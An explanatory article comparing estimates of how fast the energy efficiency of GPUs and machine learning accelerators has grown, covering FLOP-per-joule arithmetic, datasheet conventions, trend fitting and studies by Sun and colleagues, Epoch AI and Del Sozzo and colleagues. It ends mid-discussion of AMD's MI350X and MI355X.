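# How fast the energy efficiency of GPUs and machine learning chips has improved

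## What FLOP per watt measures and how a doubling time is estimated

A computer chip's energy efficiency is the amount of arithmetic it performs per unit of electrical energy. For graphics processing units (GPUs) and other machine learning chips, the usual measure is FLOP per watt. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. GPUs were first built to draw images on a screen, which requires a very large number of simple calculations in parallel, as neural networks do. Chips that speed up machine learning are called accelerators. They include GPUs from NVIDIA, the dominant maker, and other kinds of chips such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium.

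Efficiency matters because AI now uses a great deal of electricity. According to *AI energy use*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, the power needed to train the largest models was doubling every year as of 2025, while hardware efficiency was improving by roughly 40% a year. The 40% figure is uncertain. Published estimates of how fast efficiency has risen since the late 2000s range from a doubling about every 1.6 years to a doubling every four, which over a decade implies a gain of anywhere from less than six times to about eighty times. The estimates differ mostly because the studies counted different things.

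Researchers who took up this question in the 2010s had expectations based on ordinary computers. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) found that computations per kilowatt-hour, at full load and with measured power, doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey later reanalyzed the same data and found a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000. This slowdown fits the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern in which smaller transistors needed proportionally less power.

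### Operations, watts and joules

A watt is a rate, one joule of energy per second. FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs each second, is a rate too. Divide one by the other and the seconds cancel, as Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, set out:

FLOP/s ÷ watts = (FLOP ÷ seconds) ÷ (joules ÷ seconds) = FLOP ÷ joules

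"FLOP per watt" is shorthand for FLOP/s per watt, which equals the number of operations the chip performs per joule.

The notation is easy to misread because many authors write FLOPs for a count of operations and FLOPS for operations per second. The figures also depend on what counts as one operation. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network, consists of multiply-adds, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Desislavov and colleagues count each multiply-add as two operations, as do chipmakers in their ratings. Counting it as one would halve every figure.

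Dividing the number of operations a task needs by a chip's FLOP per joule gives the energy the task uses. EfficientNet-L2, an image classifier that held the accuracy record in 2021, needs 1,040 billion FLOP to label one picture. A chip that performs 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule would use about three-quarters of a joule to label it, assuming the chip works at its rated efficiency.

### What goes into a datasheet figure

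The 1.4 trillion is the rating of NVIDIA's H100, a data-center GPU from 2022. In its 700-watt version, the chip can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second (990 TFLOP/s):

990 × 10^12 FLOP/s ÷ 700 W ≈ 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the same value for the H100. Its inverse is about 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation. The calculation is simple, but both inputs depend on conventions, and a different convention can change the result several times over.

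The 990 is a peak performance figure, the highest rate on the maker's datasheet. Makers calculate peak figures rather than measuring them. The H100 has 16,896 ordinary 32-bit cores, according to NVIDIA's white paper on its design. Each core completes one multiply-add, or two FLOP, per tick of the chip's clock. At about 1.98 billion ticks a second, the total is 66.9 TFLOP/s, which is the chip's 32-bit rating. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) points out that NVIDIA assumes the "boost" clock here, a speed the chip can hold only for a limited time. Some researchers prefer the slower base clock for that reason, including Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019) in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*. Real programs stay below the peak on either clock. Machine learning training achieves 20% to 70% of it, according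 to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). Peak performance is still the standard measure because makers publish it for nearly every chip, including chips that nobody has benchmarked in years.

The 700 watts is the chip's thermal design power (TDP), the maker's rating of how much heat the cooling system has to remove. Practically all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, so TDP can stand in for power draw, though actual draw can be higher or lower. TDP is partly a design decision. NVIDIA's product page also lists the H100 NVL, a card version with a limit of 350 to 400 watts and a dense 16-bit rating that works out to about 835 TFLOP/s. At 400 watts, that is 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, almost 50% more than the 700-watt version of the same generation. Chips generally become less efficient when their makers push them for speed, so the efficiency recorded in a dataset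 can depend considerably on which version a researcher enters.

A chip's efficiency rating also depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses to store each number and what those bits stand for. A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold the exponent (how large the number is), and the rest hold the digits. FP64, FP32 and FP16 are floating-point formats of 64, 32 and 16 bits. BF16 is another 16-bit floating-point format, TF32 has 19 bits despite its name, and INT8 stores 8-bit whole numbers. The H100 supports two 8-bit floating-point formats, one with four exponent bits and three digit bits and the other with five and two, so a programmer who wants more range has to give up precision. An operation counts as one FLOP whether its numbers have 16 bits or 64, but shorter numbers need less circuitry and less memory traffic,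 so a chip's efficiency rating rises as the format shrinks.

Tensor cores are units inside the chip that only multiply matrices. The name is NVIDIA's; AMD calls its units Matrix Cores and Intel calls its units Matrix Engines. An ordinary core performs one multiply-add per clock tick. The first tensor cores, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017, each multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third, for 64 multiply-adds per tick. The H100's tensor cores are much faster than its ordinary cores even when both use the same number format. For 16-bit work, Lockwood's hardware notes list unrounded figures of 133.8 TFLOP/s on the ordinary cores and 989.4 TFLOP/s on the tensor cores.

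Finally, ratings come in dense and sparse versions. A dense rating counts every operation. A sparse rating applies to data in which at least two of every four consecutive values are zero; the tensor cores skip the zeros, and the maker doubles the rating. Many workloads don't have such data. NVIDIA's product page lists the H100's sparse 16-bit tensor performance, 1,979 TFLOP/s, with an asterisk. A reader who misses the asterisk will calculate 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, twice the dense value, while one who leaves out the tensor cores will get 0.19 × 10^12. These results differ by a factor of fifteen for the same chip, format and power rating.

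### From a set of chips to a doubling time

To estimate a rate of progress, a researcher lists chips with their release dates, works out FLOP per joule for each one, and fits an exponential curve. In the notation of Del Sozzo and colleagues, the curve is

Y = αe^(βt)

where Y is the efficiency, t is the date in years, α sets the level at the starting date and β sets the speed of growth. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line:

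ln Y = ln α + βt

Ordinary least squares then finds the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points. Working in logarithms also keeps the newest chips from dominating the fit just because their efficiency values are much larger. A chip with twice the efficiency of the trend and a chip with half of it are equally far from the line.

The slope β is the whole result, and the two ways of reporting it are conversions. After one year efficiency has grown by a factor of e^β, so annual growth is e^β − 1. The doubling time is the T that makes e^(βT) equal 2, which is ln 2/β, or about 0.693/β. For the fastest NVIDIA data-center GPU of each year, at 16 bits, Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth of 55.4% a year. That corresponds to a slope of 0.441 and a doubling time of 1.57 years. (It is also, to the second decimal, Koomey's figure for computers from 1946 to 2009.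 This is a coincidence.)

Because efficiency is performance divided by power, the slope of log efficiency over a given set of chips equals the slope of log performance minus the slope of log power. In the series just mentioned, peak performance grew by 68.7% a year and TDP by 8.6%. Dividing 1.687 by 1.086 gives 1.553, which matches the efficiency figure to within rounding. Performance changed much more than power in this series. When two studies disagree about efficiency, the same breakdown can show whether they differ on performance or on power.

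A growth rate fitted to all the chips can differ considerably from one calculated from only the first and last. TDP in that series rose from 170.9 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. Those two points alone imply growth of nearly 11% a year, while the fit gives 8.6%, because the last chip lies well above the line through the others. Claims that compare one old chip with one new one are just as sensitive to the choice of chips.

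The table converts the rates that appear often in the literature on GPUs and accelerators. In the bottom three rows, the annual rate is the starting figure, and the ten-year gain is calculated from it.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 19% | 5.7 times |
| 3.0 years | 26% | 10 times |
| 2.7 years | 29% | 13 times |
| 2.4 years | 34% | 19 times |
| 2.1 years | 40% | 29 times |
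| 1.6 years | 55% | 80 times |

The top two rows show the ends of the range that Sun and colleagues give for GPUs, three to four years. Small differences in annual rates compound, so after ten years the gain at 55% a year is nearly three times the gain at 40%. Rounding can also mislead. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 40% a year is described as "doubled every 2 years", but an exact two-year doubling would be 41% a year. A 40% increase in operations per joule means 29% less energy per operation, since 1/1.4 is 0.71.

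### What the interval around a slope covers

Chips scatter around any trend line, so the slope is uncertain, and careful studies report an interval with it. Del Sozzo and colleagues give 90% confidence intervals. They start from the standard error of the slope β, which measures how much β would vary from one sample of chips to another. They then use the delta method, a standard approximation, to calculate the standard errors of annual growth and doubling time. The standard error of annual growth is e^β times that of β, and the standard error of the doubling time is (ln 2)/β² times that of β.

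Because of the division by β², the same error in the slope produces a larger error in the doubling time when the trend is slower. Suppose two studies each estimate their slope to within 0.02. A doubling time of 1.57 years would then have an error of about 0.07 years, while a doubling time of three years would have an error of 0.26 years. Both studies measure the annual growth in log efficiency equally precisely, and their errors differ only because the slope is converted to a doubling time.

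For its 2023 survey, Epoch AI used bootstrapping instead. It drew a new random sample from the original chips, in which some chips could appear more than once and others not at all, and fitted the line again. It repeated this a thousand times and took the middle 90% of the results as the interval. For 32-bit efficiency across 43 machine learning chips, this gave a doubling time of 3.0 years, with an interval from 2.7 to 3.3 years.

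Both methods estimate only how far sampling variation could have moved the slope, assuming a given kind of chip, number format and period, and steady exponential growth. The two trends describe different things, so the large gap between the 1.57 years above and the range of 2.7 to 3.3 years is not evidence that either figure is wrong. The interval also doesn't account for changes in the growth rate. If efficiency jumped when tensor cores arrived but grew at an ordinary pace before and after, a straight-line fit would average the jump into the yearly rate, and the interval around that rate might still be fairly narrow.

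An error in the data biases the trend only if it grows or shrinks over the years. If every chip really drew 80% of its TDP, all the points would shift upward by the same amount, which would change α but not β. The trend would be biased if newer chips ran closer to their power limits than older ones did, or fell further short of their peak performance. A confidence interval doesn't account for such errors. It may also be too narrow because the 102 boards in the dataset of Del Sozzo and colleagues include closely related ones, such as at least four versions of the V100, which are hardly independent evidence about the pace of progress.

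### The choices that separate the estimates

Estimates of the doubling time differ mostly because of four choices: which chips are in the sample, which number format their ratings refer to, whether the trend line is fitted to all the chips or only the best, and which years it covers.

The studies used very different samples. Sun and colleagues tried to include every GPU that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA had released since 2000, and ended up with 1,929, mostly for personal computers. Del Sozzo's group included only NVIDIA's data-center products. There is some evidence that the choice of sample affects the estimated doubling time less than one might expect. Epoch AI ran the same 32-bit calculation on its machine learning chips and on a general collection of 1,948 GPUs, and got doubling times of 3.0 and 2.7 years, a difference of about four months.

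The number format affects the estimate much more. Suppose a trend line starts in 2007 and ends with the H100 in 2022. The H100 is rated at 66.9 TFLOP/s on ordinary 32-bit cores and 989.4 on 16-bit tensor cores, nearly fifteen times as much for the same 700 watts. The 2007 chip has only a 32-bit rating, so its figure is the same in both cases. Spread over fifteen years, a factor of fifteen comes to about 20% a year, enough to raise annual growth from 26% to about 51%. This calculation uses only two endpoints and is no substitute for a fit, but it suggests that the change of format alone accounts for most of the difference between a three-year doubling time and a 1.6-year one. Whether that gain belongs in the trend depends on the purpose. People who train neural networks benefited from it, but hardware designers can move from 32 bits to 16 only once.

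Restricting the trend line to the best chips removes budget models, which makers often build with older manufacturing processes. Del Sozzo and colleagues defined the best chip as the fastest of each year, which is usually also among those that use the most power. The speed of these top chips at 16 bits grew faster than that of all chips (68.7% a year against 62.3%), but so did their TDP (8.6% a year against 4.6%). Their performance per watt therefore improved at close to the same rate as that of all chips. A line through the most efficient chip of each year could have a different slope.

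The choice of years affects the estimated doubling time. The same Koomey data give 1.57 years for the whole period and 2.6 years for the part after 2000. For GPUs, the important date is 2017, when tensor cores arrived. A 16-bit series that stops before then excludes them, and one that begins shortly before then includes their arrival in the normal pace.

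## The 32-bit surveys of 2019 and 2023

Two of the slower estimates come from surveys of 32-bit performance, published by Sun and colleagues in 2019 and by Epoch AI in 2023. Both surveys used ratings for a chip's ordinary cores, ignoring tensor cores, and found doubling times between 2.7 and 4 years. They are now mainly of historical interest, because later estimates that count tensor cores are faster, at 40% a year from Epoch AI in 2024 and 55% a year from Del Sozzo and colleagues. The 32-bit figures are still useful because they track the same kind of operation across all the chips, so changes in number format don't inflate them.

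### How Sun and colleagues counted

Sun and colleagues wanted to test whether Dennard scaling and Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) still held. They mentioned machine learning only as one of several uses of GPUs. Besides their 1,929 GPUs, they collected data on 2,102 CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software, for a total of 4,031 products. The data came from the makers' websites and two online databases, TechPowerUp and WikiChip. For each product they recorded the release date, clock speed, TDP, transistor count, die size (the area of the chip's silicon) and process size, a figure in nanometers that labels each generation of manufacturing technology and roughly tracks transistor size.

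Their use of the base clock instead of the boost clock noticeably lowers the performance figures. Epoch AI lists a base clock of 1,095 MHz and a boost clock of 1,410 MHz for NVIDIA's A100, a data-center GPU from 2020. Peak performance is proportional to clock speed, so the A100's rating is 29% higher on the boost clock.

For power they used TDP, which they considered a reasonable estimate of a chip's average power when it runs regular workloads at its base clock. By that reasoning, TDP should be paired with base-clock performance. Dividing a boost-clock rating by TDP mixes two operating states, because a chip that stayed at its boost clock would soon exceed its TDP. Del Sozzo and colleagues acknowledge this about their own data.

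Some graphics cards carry more than one GPU, and for those the group entered only one of the chips. NVIDIA's K80 is an example. This does no harm as long as performance and power both refer to a single chip. But a TDP can describe a whole card, and anyone who divides one chip's performance by the TDP of a two-chip card will get half the right efficiency. Sun and colleagues do not explain how they split a card's TDP. (They treated several pieces of silicon in one package as one chip, and they put processors that combine a CPU and a GPU with the CPUs.)

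The survey covers only 32-bit and 64-bit performance, so its results could not have included tensor cores. NVIDIA's first tensor cores, from 2017, multiplied 16-bit numbers, and NVIDIA did not extend them to 32-bit work until 2020. The most powerful GPUs in the survey reached about 16 TFLOP/s.

From these ratings, Sun and colleagues concluded that GPU efficiency was growing exponentially, with FLOP per watt doubling about every three to four years, or 19% to 26% a year. They gave no fitted slope or uncertainty interval, so they seem to have read the range off their scatter plot. They also reported that the power needed for a given level of performance halved every three to four years, but this restates the same result and is not additional evidence. In the same data, the smallest GPU of 2019, which also used the least power, was faster than the flagship of 2007.

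In the survey, the TDP of flagship GPUs also rose from around 150 watts to around 300, which the first cards reached between 2010 and 2012. Increases then slowed because air and water cooling could not remove much more heat. Efficiency became so important for speed because a maker that cannot raise a chip's power can make it faster only by getting more operations out of each joule.

### Power per transistor and per square millimeter

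Under Dennard scaling, a square millimeter of silicon should draw the same power however many transistors it holds. The power of a single transistor then follows from a division:

watts per transistor = watts per mm² ÷ transistors per mm²

If watts per square millimeter stay constant while makers fit twice as many transistors into the same area, each transistor uses half as much power. Sun and colleagues tested this only on GPUs made by TSMC, because manufacturers measure process size in different ways. They had to leave out CPUs, since Intel had stopped publishing transistor counts and die sizes.

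Power per transistor kept falling as process sizes shrank, while power per square millimeter mostly stayed between 1.2 and 1.8 watts. Chips at 28, 16 and 14 nanometers drew more power for their area than the others. Sun and colleagues also list 16 nanometers among the especially efficient generations, which makes sense only if those chips used little power per transistor despite using a lot per square millimeter. At 7 nanometers, the newest generation at the time, power per square millimeter was higher than for 98% of the chips from all other generations. Sun and colleagues did not conclude from this that Dennard scaling had ended, because only eight 7-nanometer GPUs existed.

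The range of 1.2 to 1.8 watts per square millimeter looks too high. According to Epoch AI, the A100 has a TDP of 400 watts and a die of 826 mm², or 0.48 watts per square millimeter. A 300-watt flagship would fall inside the range only if its die measured between 167 and 250 mm², which is small for a flagship. The conclusion about Dennard scaling depends on the comparison between generations, so an error that scaled every generation's value equally would not affect it. The absolute values are probably not safe to reuse.

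Sun and colleagues named clock speed as the most important reason that GPUs got faster, since it tripled from about 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz. This is hard to accept because FLOP/s grows by a factor of about 37 in twelve years if it doubles every 2.3 years, as Epoch AI estimates, and a tripling of the clock speed accounts for less than a third of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, which used 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, points to the number of cores instead. The number of cores alone accounted for 94% of the variation in log FLOP/s, and clock speed alone for 48%, although clock speed was missing for roughly half of the chips. The difference matters for efficiency because a higher clock speed usually increases the energy used per operation, and chips that gained speed mainly from extra cores could avoid much of that increase.

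### Epoch AI's two datasets

Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos wrote the 2023 survey for Epoch AI and, unlike Sun and colleagues, focused on machine learning from the start. They listed 47 accelerators, released between 2010 and 2023, that researchers had commonly used in notable machine learning experiments. Most were NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs. They compared these with 1,948 general GPUs from 2006 to 2021, using a dataset based on Sun's. Few of those GPUs had been used to train a notable model.

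The machine learning list therefore included chips only if researchers had used them. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, the database to which the organization now refers readers, also includes chips clearly built for machine learning, even if no documented training run used them.

The 2023 survey divided peak 32-bit performance by TDP and found that efficiency doubled every 3.0 years for machine learning chips and every 2.7 years for general GPUs. Peak performance grew faster, doubling every 2.3 years in both groups. The most efficient machine learning chip was the L40, a 2022 NVIDIA data-center GPU that reaches about 90 TFLOP/s at 300 watts, or 302 GFLOP/s per watt.

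The doubling time of 3.0 years has a bootstrap interval of 2.7 to 3.3 years. To calculate the interval, Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples of 43 from the 43 chips with the necessary data. The same chip can be drawn more than once, so an average sample contains about 27 different chips and leaves out the other 16. The interval therefore shows how much the result depends on which chips were in the list. The equivalent annual growth rate is 26%, with an interval of 23% to 29%.

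Epoch AI's figures for general GPUs also allow a rough check of Sun's account of where efficiency comes from. In *Predicting GPU Performance*, Epoch AI found that the median GPU's FLOP/s doubled every 2.34 years and that the number of transistors per GPU doubled every 2.68 years. These rates are 34% and 30% a year, so the arithmetic performed per transistor grew by only about 4% a year. Efficiency grew by 29%. The rest of that growth must have come from lower power per transistor, which works out to a fall of about 20% a year:

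1.04 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.29

On a logarithmic scale, about 85% of the efficiency gain came from transistors that used less power and 15% from getting more arithmetic out of each transistor. These shares are approximate because the three doubling times may not have been calculated from exactly the same chips. But they fit Sun's finding that power per transistor was still falling, and they suggest that 32-bit efficiency depended heavily on manufacturing. That would help explain why the 32-bit trend is both steady and slow.

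Epoch AI inferred from the survey that energy was not yet a realistic bottleneck for larger training runs, since efficiency was growing only slightly slower than performance. That conclusion has held up less well. The comparison shows that the power of a single chip was rising slowly, but a training run can also grow by using more chips, which raises its total power even if the power of each chip stays the same.

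### Why two surveys with shared data differ

Epoch AI built its general dataset on Sun's, and both surveys divided 32-bit performance by TDP. Sun and colleagues gave a doubling time of three to four years for GPUs, and Epoch AI gave 2.7 years. The difference is small, since doubling every 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year, and doubling every three years means 26%. A range read off a plot and rounded to whole years could easily be off by that much.

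The two collections also overlap less than their similar sizes suggest. Sun's list has 1,929 GPUs from 2000 to 2019, while Epoch AI's has 1,948 from 2006 to 2021. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, a 2022 study that combined 413 of Sun's GPUs with a list from a research organization called the Median Group, gives two reasons for starting in 2006. Programmers could hardly use earlier GPUs for general computing, and most of the old datasheets give no FLOP/s figure. Of the 15 older models that Epoch AI lists, 14 had no such figure, so any value for them must be an estimate.

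It isn't clear how many of these early GPUs are in Sun's efficiency plot. If there are many, they could have changed the slope of the trend line a lot, because points at either end of a period affect the slope most. The same is true of the GPUs of 2020 and 2021, which came out too late for Sun and colleagues to include.

Clock speeds may have contributed as well. Sun and colleagues used base clocks, while the figures in NVIDIA's datasheets are based on boost clocks. If the gap between the two had widened from nothing to the A100's 29% over fifteen years, a doubling time of 3.0 years on base clocks would be 2.8 years on boost clocks. The published results aren't enough to determine how much each cause contributed to the disagreement, but several small ones together would be enough to produce it.

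The treatment of multi-chip cards probably matters less. Epoch AI lists a die size of 1,122 mm² for the K80. The largest die that current equipment can print is 858 mm², so this entry must cover both of the card's chips, while Sun's covers one. As long as each group used power and performance figures for the same number of chips, the ratio of performance to power should be the same.

### A higher level but no faster growth

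Epoch AI found that machine learning chips were more efficient on average than general GPUs, but their efficiency did not grow faster.

| | Machine learning chips | General GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of peak 32-bit FLOP/s | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Doubling time of 32-bit FLOP per watt | 3.0 years | 2.7 years |
| Growth in TDP that these figures imply | about 7% a year | about 5% a year |

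Machine learning chips are more efficient at any given date because researchers tend to pick the most powerful hardware they can get, and most of it runs in data centers, where operators pay close attention to energy use. Sun and colleagues also noticed that makers use a new manufacturing process for expensive products first and often leave cheap ones on the old process for a while, which would have the same effect. If machine learning chips were always two years ahead of GPUs in general, and efficiency doubled every three years, they would be 59% more efficient at any given date, but the two trend lines would be parallel. The growth rates would differ only if the lead got longer or shorter.

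Epoch AI's 2022 study provided some evidence of a widening lead. FLOP/s doubled every 2.00 years for 26 GPUs used in machine learning, against 2.31 years for all 470 GPUs in the dataset. Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had spent more on top GPUs over time. If so, the difference reflected buyers' budgets rather than faster progress in the hardware. The intervals for the two estimates overlapped, and the difference had disappeared by the 2023 survey, which included 45 machine learning chips with a 32-bit rating.

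Epoch AI estimated that the FLOP/s of top GPUs doubled every 2.69 years, slower than the 2.34 years for the median GPU. Its best guess was that the top chips had become harder to improve while ordinary ones were still catching up.

In the table, efficiency doubled every 3.0 years for machine learning chips and every 2.7 years for general GPUs. Performance grew at the same rate in both groups, so the difference can come only from TDP. That is plausible, because the H100 has a TDP of 700 watts, while the flagships in Sun's survey mostly had TDPs of no more than 300. But when Epoch AI looked at TDP directly, it found no clear trend, only a possible increase in the latest machine learning chips. The 2.7 years for general GPUs is also right at the edge of the interval for machine learning chips. The data contain no evidence that machine learning chips improved faster at 32 bits, and they are too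 weak to show that these chips improved more slowly.

### Whether 32 bits was still the right format

A more serious objection to the 2023 survey is that people had largely stopped training models in FP32 by the time it appeared, so its measurements, though careful, would no longer apply to most training. Epoch AI's own later publications support much of this objection.

Epoch AI's 2023 survey described FP32 as still the most widely adopted format for both training and running models, citing a 2020 book by Rodriguez, which added that the industry was moving toward 16-bit formats. The claim about FP32 was probably out of date by 2023. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) used technical reports and code to identify the training format of 272 out of 837 notable models. FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of the models by about their third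 year and became the default within five. NVIDIA's chips have supported FP16 in hardware since 2016. If FP16's adoption cycle began then, it would have reached half of new models in about 2019 and become the default by about 2021.

The starting year is a guess, and the automated search made eight mistakes when checked against 194 hand-labeled models. The larger weakness is that two-thirds of the models have no identified format, including many of the best-known recent ones. Early adopters tended to be among the models with the most training compute, so the leading laboratories probably switched sooner than average. Rodriguez may have been right about 2020, but FP32 is hard to defend as the main training format of late 2023.

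In a later note on the 2022 price study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, one of its authors wrote that "FP32 is just not the right thing to look at in modern ML". The author added that the team had known this at the time, and that omitting tensor cores and shorter formats may have misled readers without a background in machine learning. They also recommended the 2023 survey as a better account of where progress comes from. That survey reports the speed-ups from shorter formats separately, but its headline figure for energy efficiency is still based on FP32. Its discussion of performance per dollar includes a warning that FP32 is biased against specialized machine learning chips. The warning applies equally to performance per watt, because both ratios use the same FP32 rating as the numerator.

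Epoch AI chose FP32 because it had data on more chips in that format, and its 2022 study had found no statistically significant difference between the growth rates of FP32 and 16-bit performance. That comparison was a weak test. Only 91 GPUs had both a price and a 16-bit rating, and the interval for the doubling time of their 16-bit FLOP/s ran from 1.9 to 5.8 years. The comparison also left out tensor cores, which have provided most of the gain at 16 bits. For the 2023 survey, Epoch AI had 16-bit tensor ratings for only eight chips and judged that too few for a trend.

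Among the best chips, measured efficiency depends heavily on the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary cores, the L40 performs 302 billion FLOP per joule, while the H100, which NVIDIA designed for training and running large models, performs only 96 billion, less than a third as many. In 16-bit arithmetic on its tensor cores, the H100 performs about 1,400 billion. At the survey's rate of 26% a year, improving from the L40's 32-bit figure to the H100's 16-bit figure would take nearly seven years.

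For the years before 2017, the 32-bit trend roughly shows the pace of the underlying hardware, with the switch to shorter formats as a separate gain on top. Afterward it becomes less reliable, because tensor cores and ordinary cores compete for space on the same chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues give this as their reason for pooling the two kinds of core. A 32-bit rating for the ordinary cores reflects the space they lose but excludes the performance the tensor cores add, so the measured trend can slow down even if the hardware is improving as fast as before.

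The two studies also differ in how they count 32-bit work on tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues count TF32, the 19-bit tensor format, as 32-bit performance, and found that the peak 32-bit performance of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs grew by 51% a year. Epoch AI's 2.3-year doubling time corresponds to 35% a year, but its "32-bit performance" refers to different hardware. The samples differ as well, so the counting method may not explain the whole gap.

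## Epoch AI's estimate of 40 percent a year for leading chips

The year after its 32-bit survey, Epoch AI switched to ratings that better reflect how laboratories train models. In October 2024, Robi Rahman reported for Epoch AI that leading GPUs and TPUs had become 40% more energy-efficient each year, which doubles their efficiency about every two years. The most efficient chips in 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores were then Meta's MTIA, a family of accelerators for its own data centers, at up to 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, and NVIDIA's H100, at up to 1.4 × 10^12. Epoch AI was still using an estimate of "roughly 40%" a year in 2026.

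### What Epoch AI documented

Rahman took the data from Epoch AI's hardware database, which launched with over 100 accelerators. According to its documentation, the database records TDP for power, keeps 16-bit tensor ratings separate from 16-bit ratings on ordinary cores, and dates each chip from when customers could first buy, rent or use it. Rahman's note doesn't define "leading", list the chips behind the trend, or give an uncertainty interval.

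Epoch AI later prepared a white paper, *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), for EPRI, an American research institute for the electric power industry. It gives the same 40% a year for nine widely used AI chips, with a confidence interval of 30% to 60%. The figure probably comes from the same analysis or an update of it. If so, "leading" means widely used rather than most efficient, and MTIA may not be among the nine chips, because Rahman's trend is for GPUs and TPUs and the database classes MTIA as neither.

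The interval corresponds to doubling times of 1.5 to 2.6 years. It includes the 55% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for NVIDIA's fastest data-center GPUs, so the two estimates are consistent. It lies just above the 2023 survey's interval, which ended at 29% a year.

The white paper is inconsistent about when the trend begins. The text gives 2019, while the caption of the chart gives 2016. This would be a trivial slip if tensor cores had not arrived in 2017. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of whether to keep AI-generated content or produce it again on demand, shows how much the starting year can matter. It tracks the energy that data-center accelerators need for a trillion 16-bit operations:

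| Chip | Year | Joules per trillion operations | Growth in efficiency since the chip above |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 14.14 | |
| A100 | 2020 | 1.28 | 82% a year |
| B200 | 2024 | 0.44 | 31% a year |

Over the whole period, energy per operation fell by about 31% a year, so efficiency grew by about 45% a year. This is close to Epoch AI's figure, but it averages a large one-time jump from the addition of tensor cores, which the P100 lacked, with much slower growth afterward. If Epoch AI's nine chips also go back to 2016, its 40% probably includes the same jump and overstates the current pace. A trend that actually started in 2019 would exclude the jump.

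### What changed since the three-year figure

In 2023, Epoch AI estimated that energy efficiency doubled every three years, or grew 26% a year. EPRI attributes the gap between this and the 40% estimate to the choice of chips. The 2023 dataset was larger and less selective, which makes its trend statistically more robust but perhaps less representative of the chips that AI companies buy. The two estimates also cover different years and use different number formats, with the 2023 estimate based on 32 bits on ordinary cores and the newer one on 16 bits on tensor cores.

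Halving the number of bits does not seem to explain much by itself. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman reports that 16-bit performance grew by 36% a year, about the same as 32-bit performance, and that tensor cores and specialized formats added further gains. Tensor cores also do not steepen a trend if all the chips have them. According to its database entry, the A100 performs about 48 billion 32-bit operations per joule on its ordinary cores and 775 billion 16-bit operations per joule on its tensor cores. Between the A100 and the H100, the 32-bit figure doubled while the 16-bit figure rose by only about 80%, so the 2023 method gives the faster progress of the two for that generation.

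So the new format can raise the growth rate a lot, but mainly in a series that begins before 2017. If a series begins later, the choice of chips or the period has to explain the higher rate.

The choice of chips could affect the estimated trend even if the underlying technology improves at the same pace everywhere. The trend for leading chips is steeper than the trend for all chips only if the leaders' advantage grows, and some ways of choosing leaders make it grow almost automatically. For example, a researcher might keep only the chips that set an efficiency record. The oldest chip in the data counts as a record because nothing came before it, so it may be ordinary, while each later chip on the list had to be more efficient than every earlier chip. Such a list tends to start near the average and end well above it. If the leaders' advantage grew from nothing to a factor of two in eight years,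 a trend of 26% a year would become 37%.

The market has also grown, and the best of fifty chips will usually be further above average than the best of five. Epoch AI apparently chose chips by popularity, which is a milder form of selection but still relies on hindsight, since chips that turn out badly don't become popular.

It is hard to know how large this effect was for the nine chips without the list. It may be small, since Del Sozzo and colleagues found almost no such gap between NVIDIA's fastest data-center GPUs and the rest. A comparison that included cheap consumer cards might give a different result, but among data-center chips the arrival of tensor cores looks like a better explanation than selection.

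The difference between the two rates matters for forecasts. EPRI estimates the growth of the power needed for the largest training runs by dividing the growth in computation by the growth in training time and in efficiency:

4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.40) ≈ 2.27 times a year

If efficiency grows 26% a year instead of 40%, the result is a factor of 2.52 a year. After five years, the same computation would require 69% more power at the slower rate. EPRI uses the average of the two rates, 33% a year, as the baseline for its forecast. That is a reasonable hedge, though the average of a 32-bit trend and a 16-bit trend does not describe any particular set of chips.

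### How a low-power chip can set the record

MTIA was about 50% more efficient than the H100. Meta could design it for a narrower job, largely inference (running a finished model rather than training one). This allows several savings, though the published efficiency figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

A chip that runs more slowly can use a lower voltage. The energy needed to charge a wire inside a chip is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a 10% lower voltage saves 19% of that energy. Near the top of a chip's speed range, a small increase in speed can take much more power, as two of AMD's 2025 accelerators show. The MI350X and the MI355X have the same number of processing units and transistors. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs*, the MI350X is meant for air-cooled servers, and the MI355X uses more power in liquid-cooled ones. The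 MI355X's peak clock speed and 16-bit performance rating are both 9% higher, but its power rating is 40% higher, so it is 22% less efficient.

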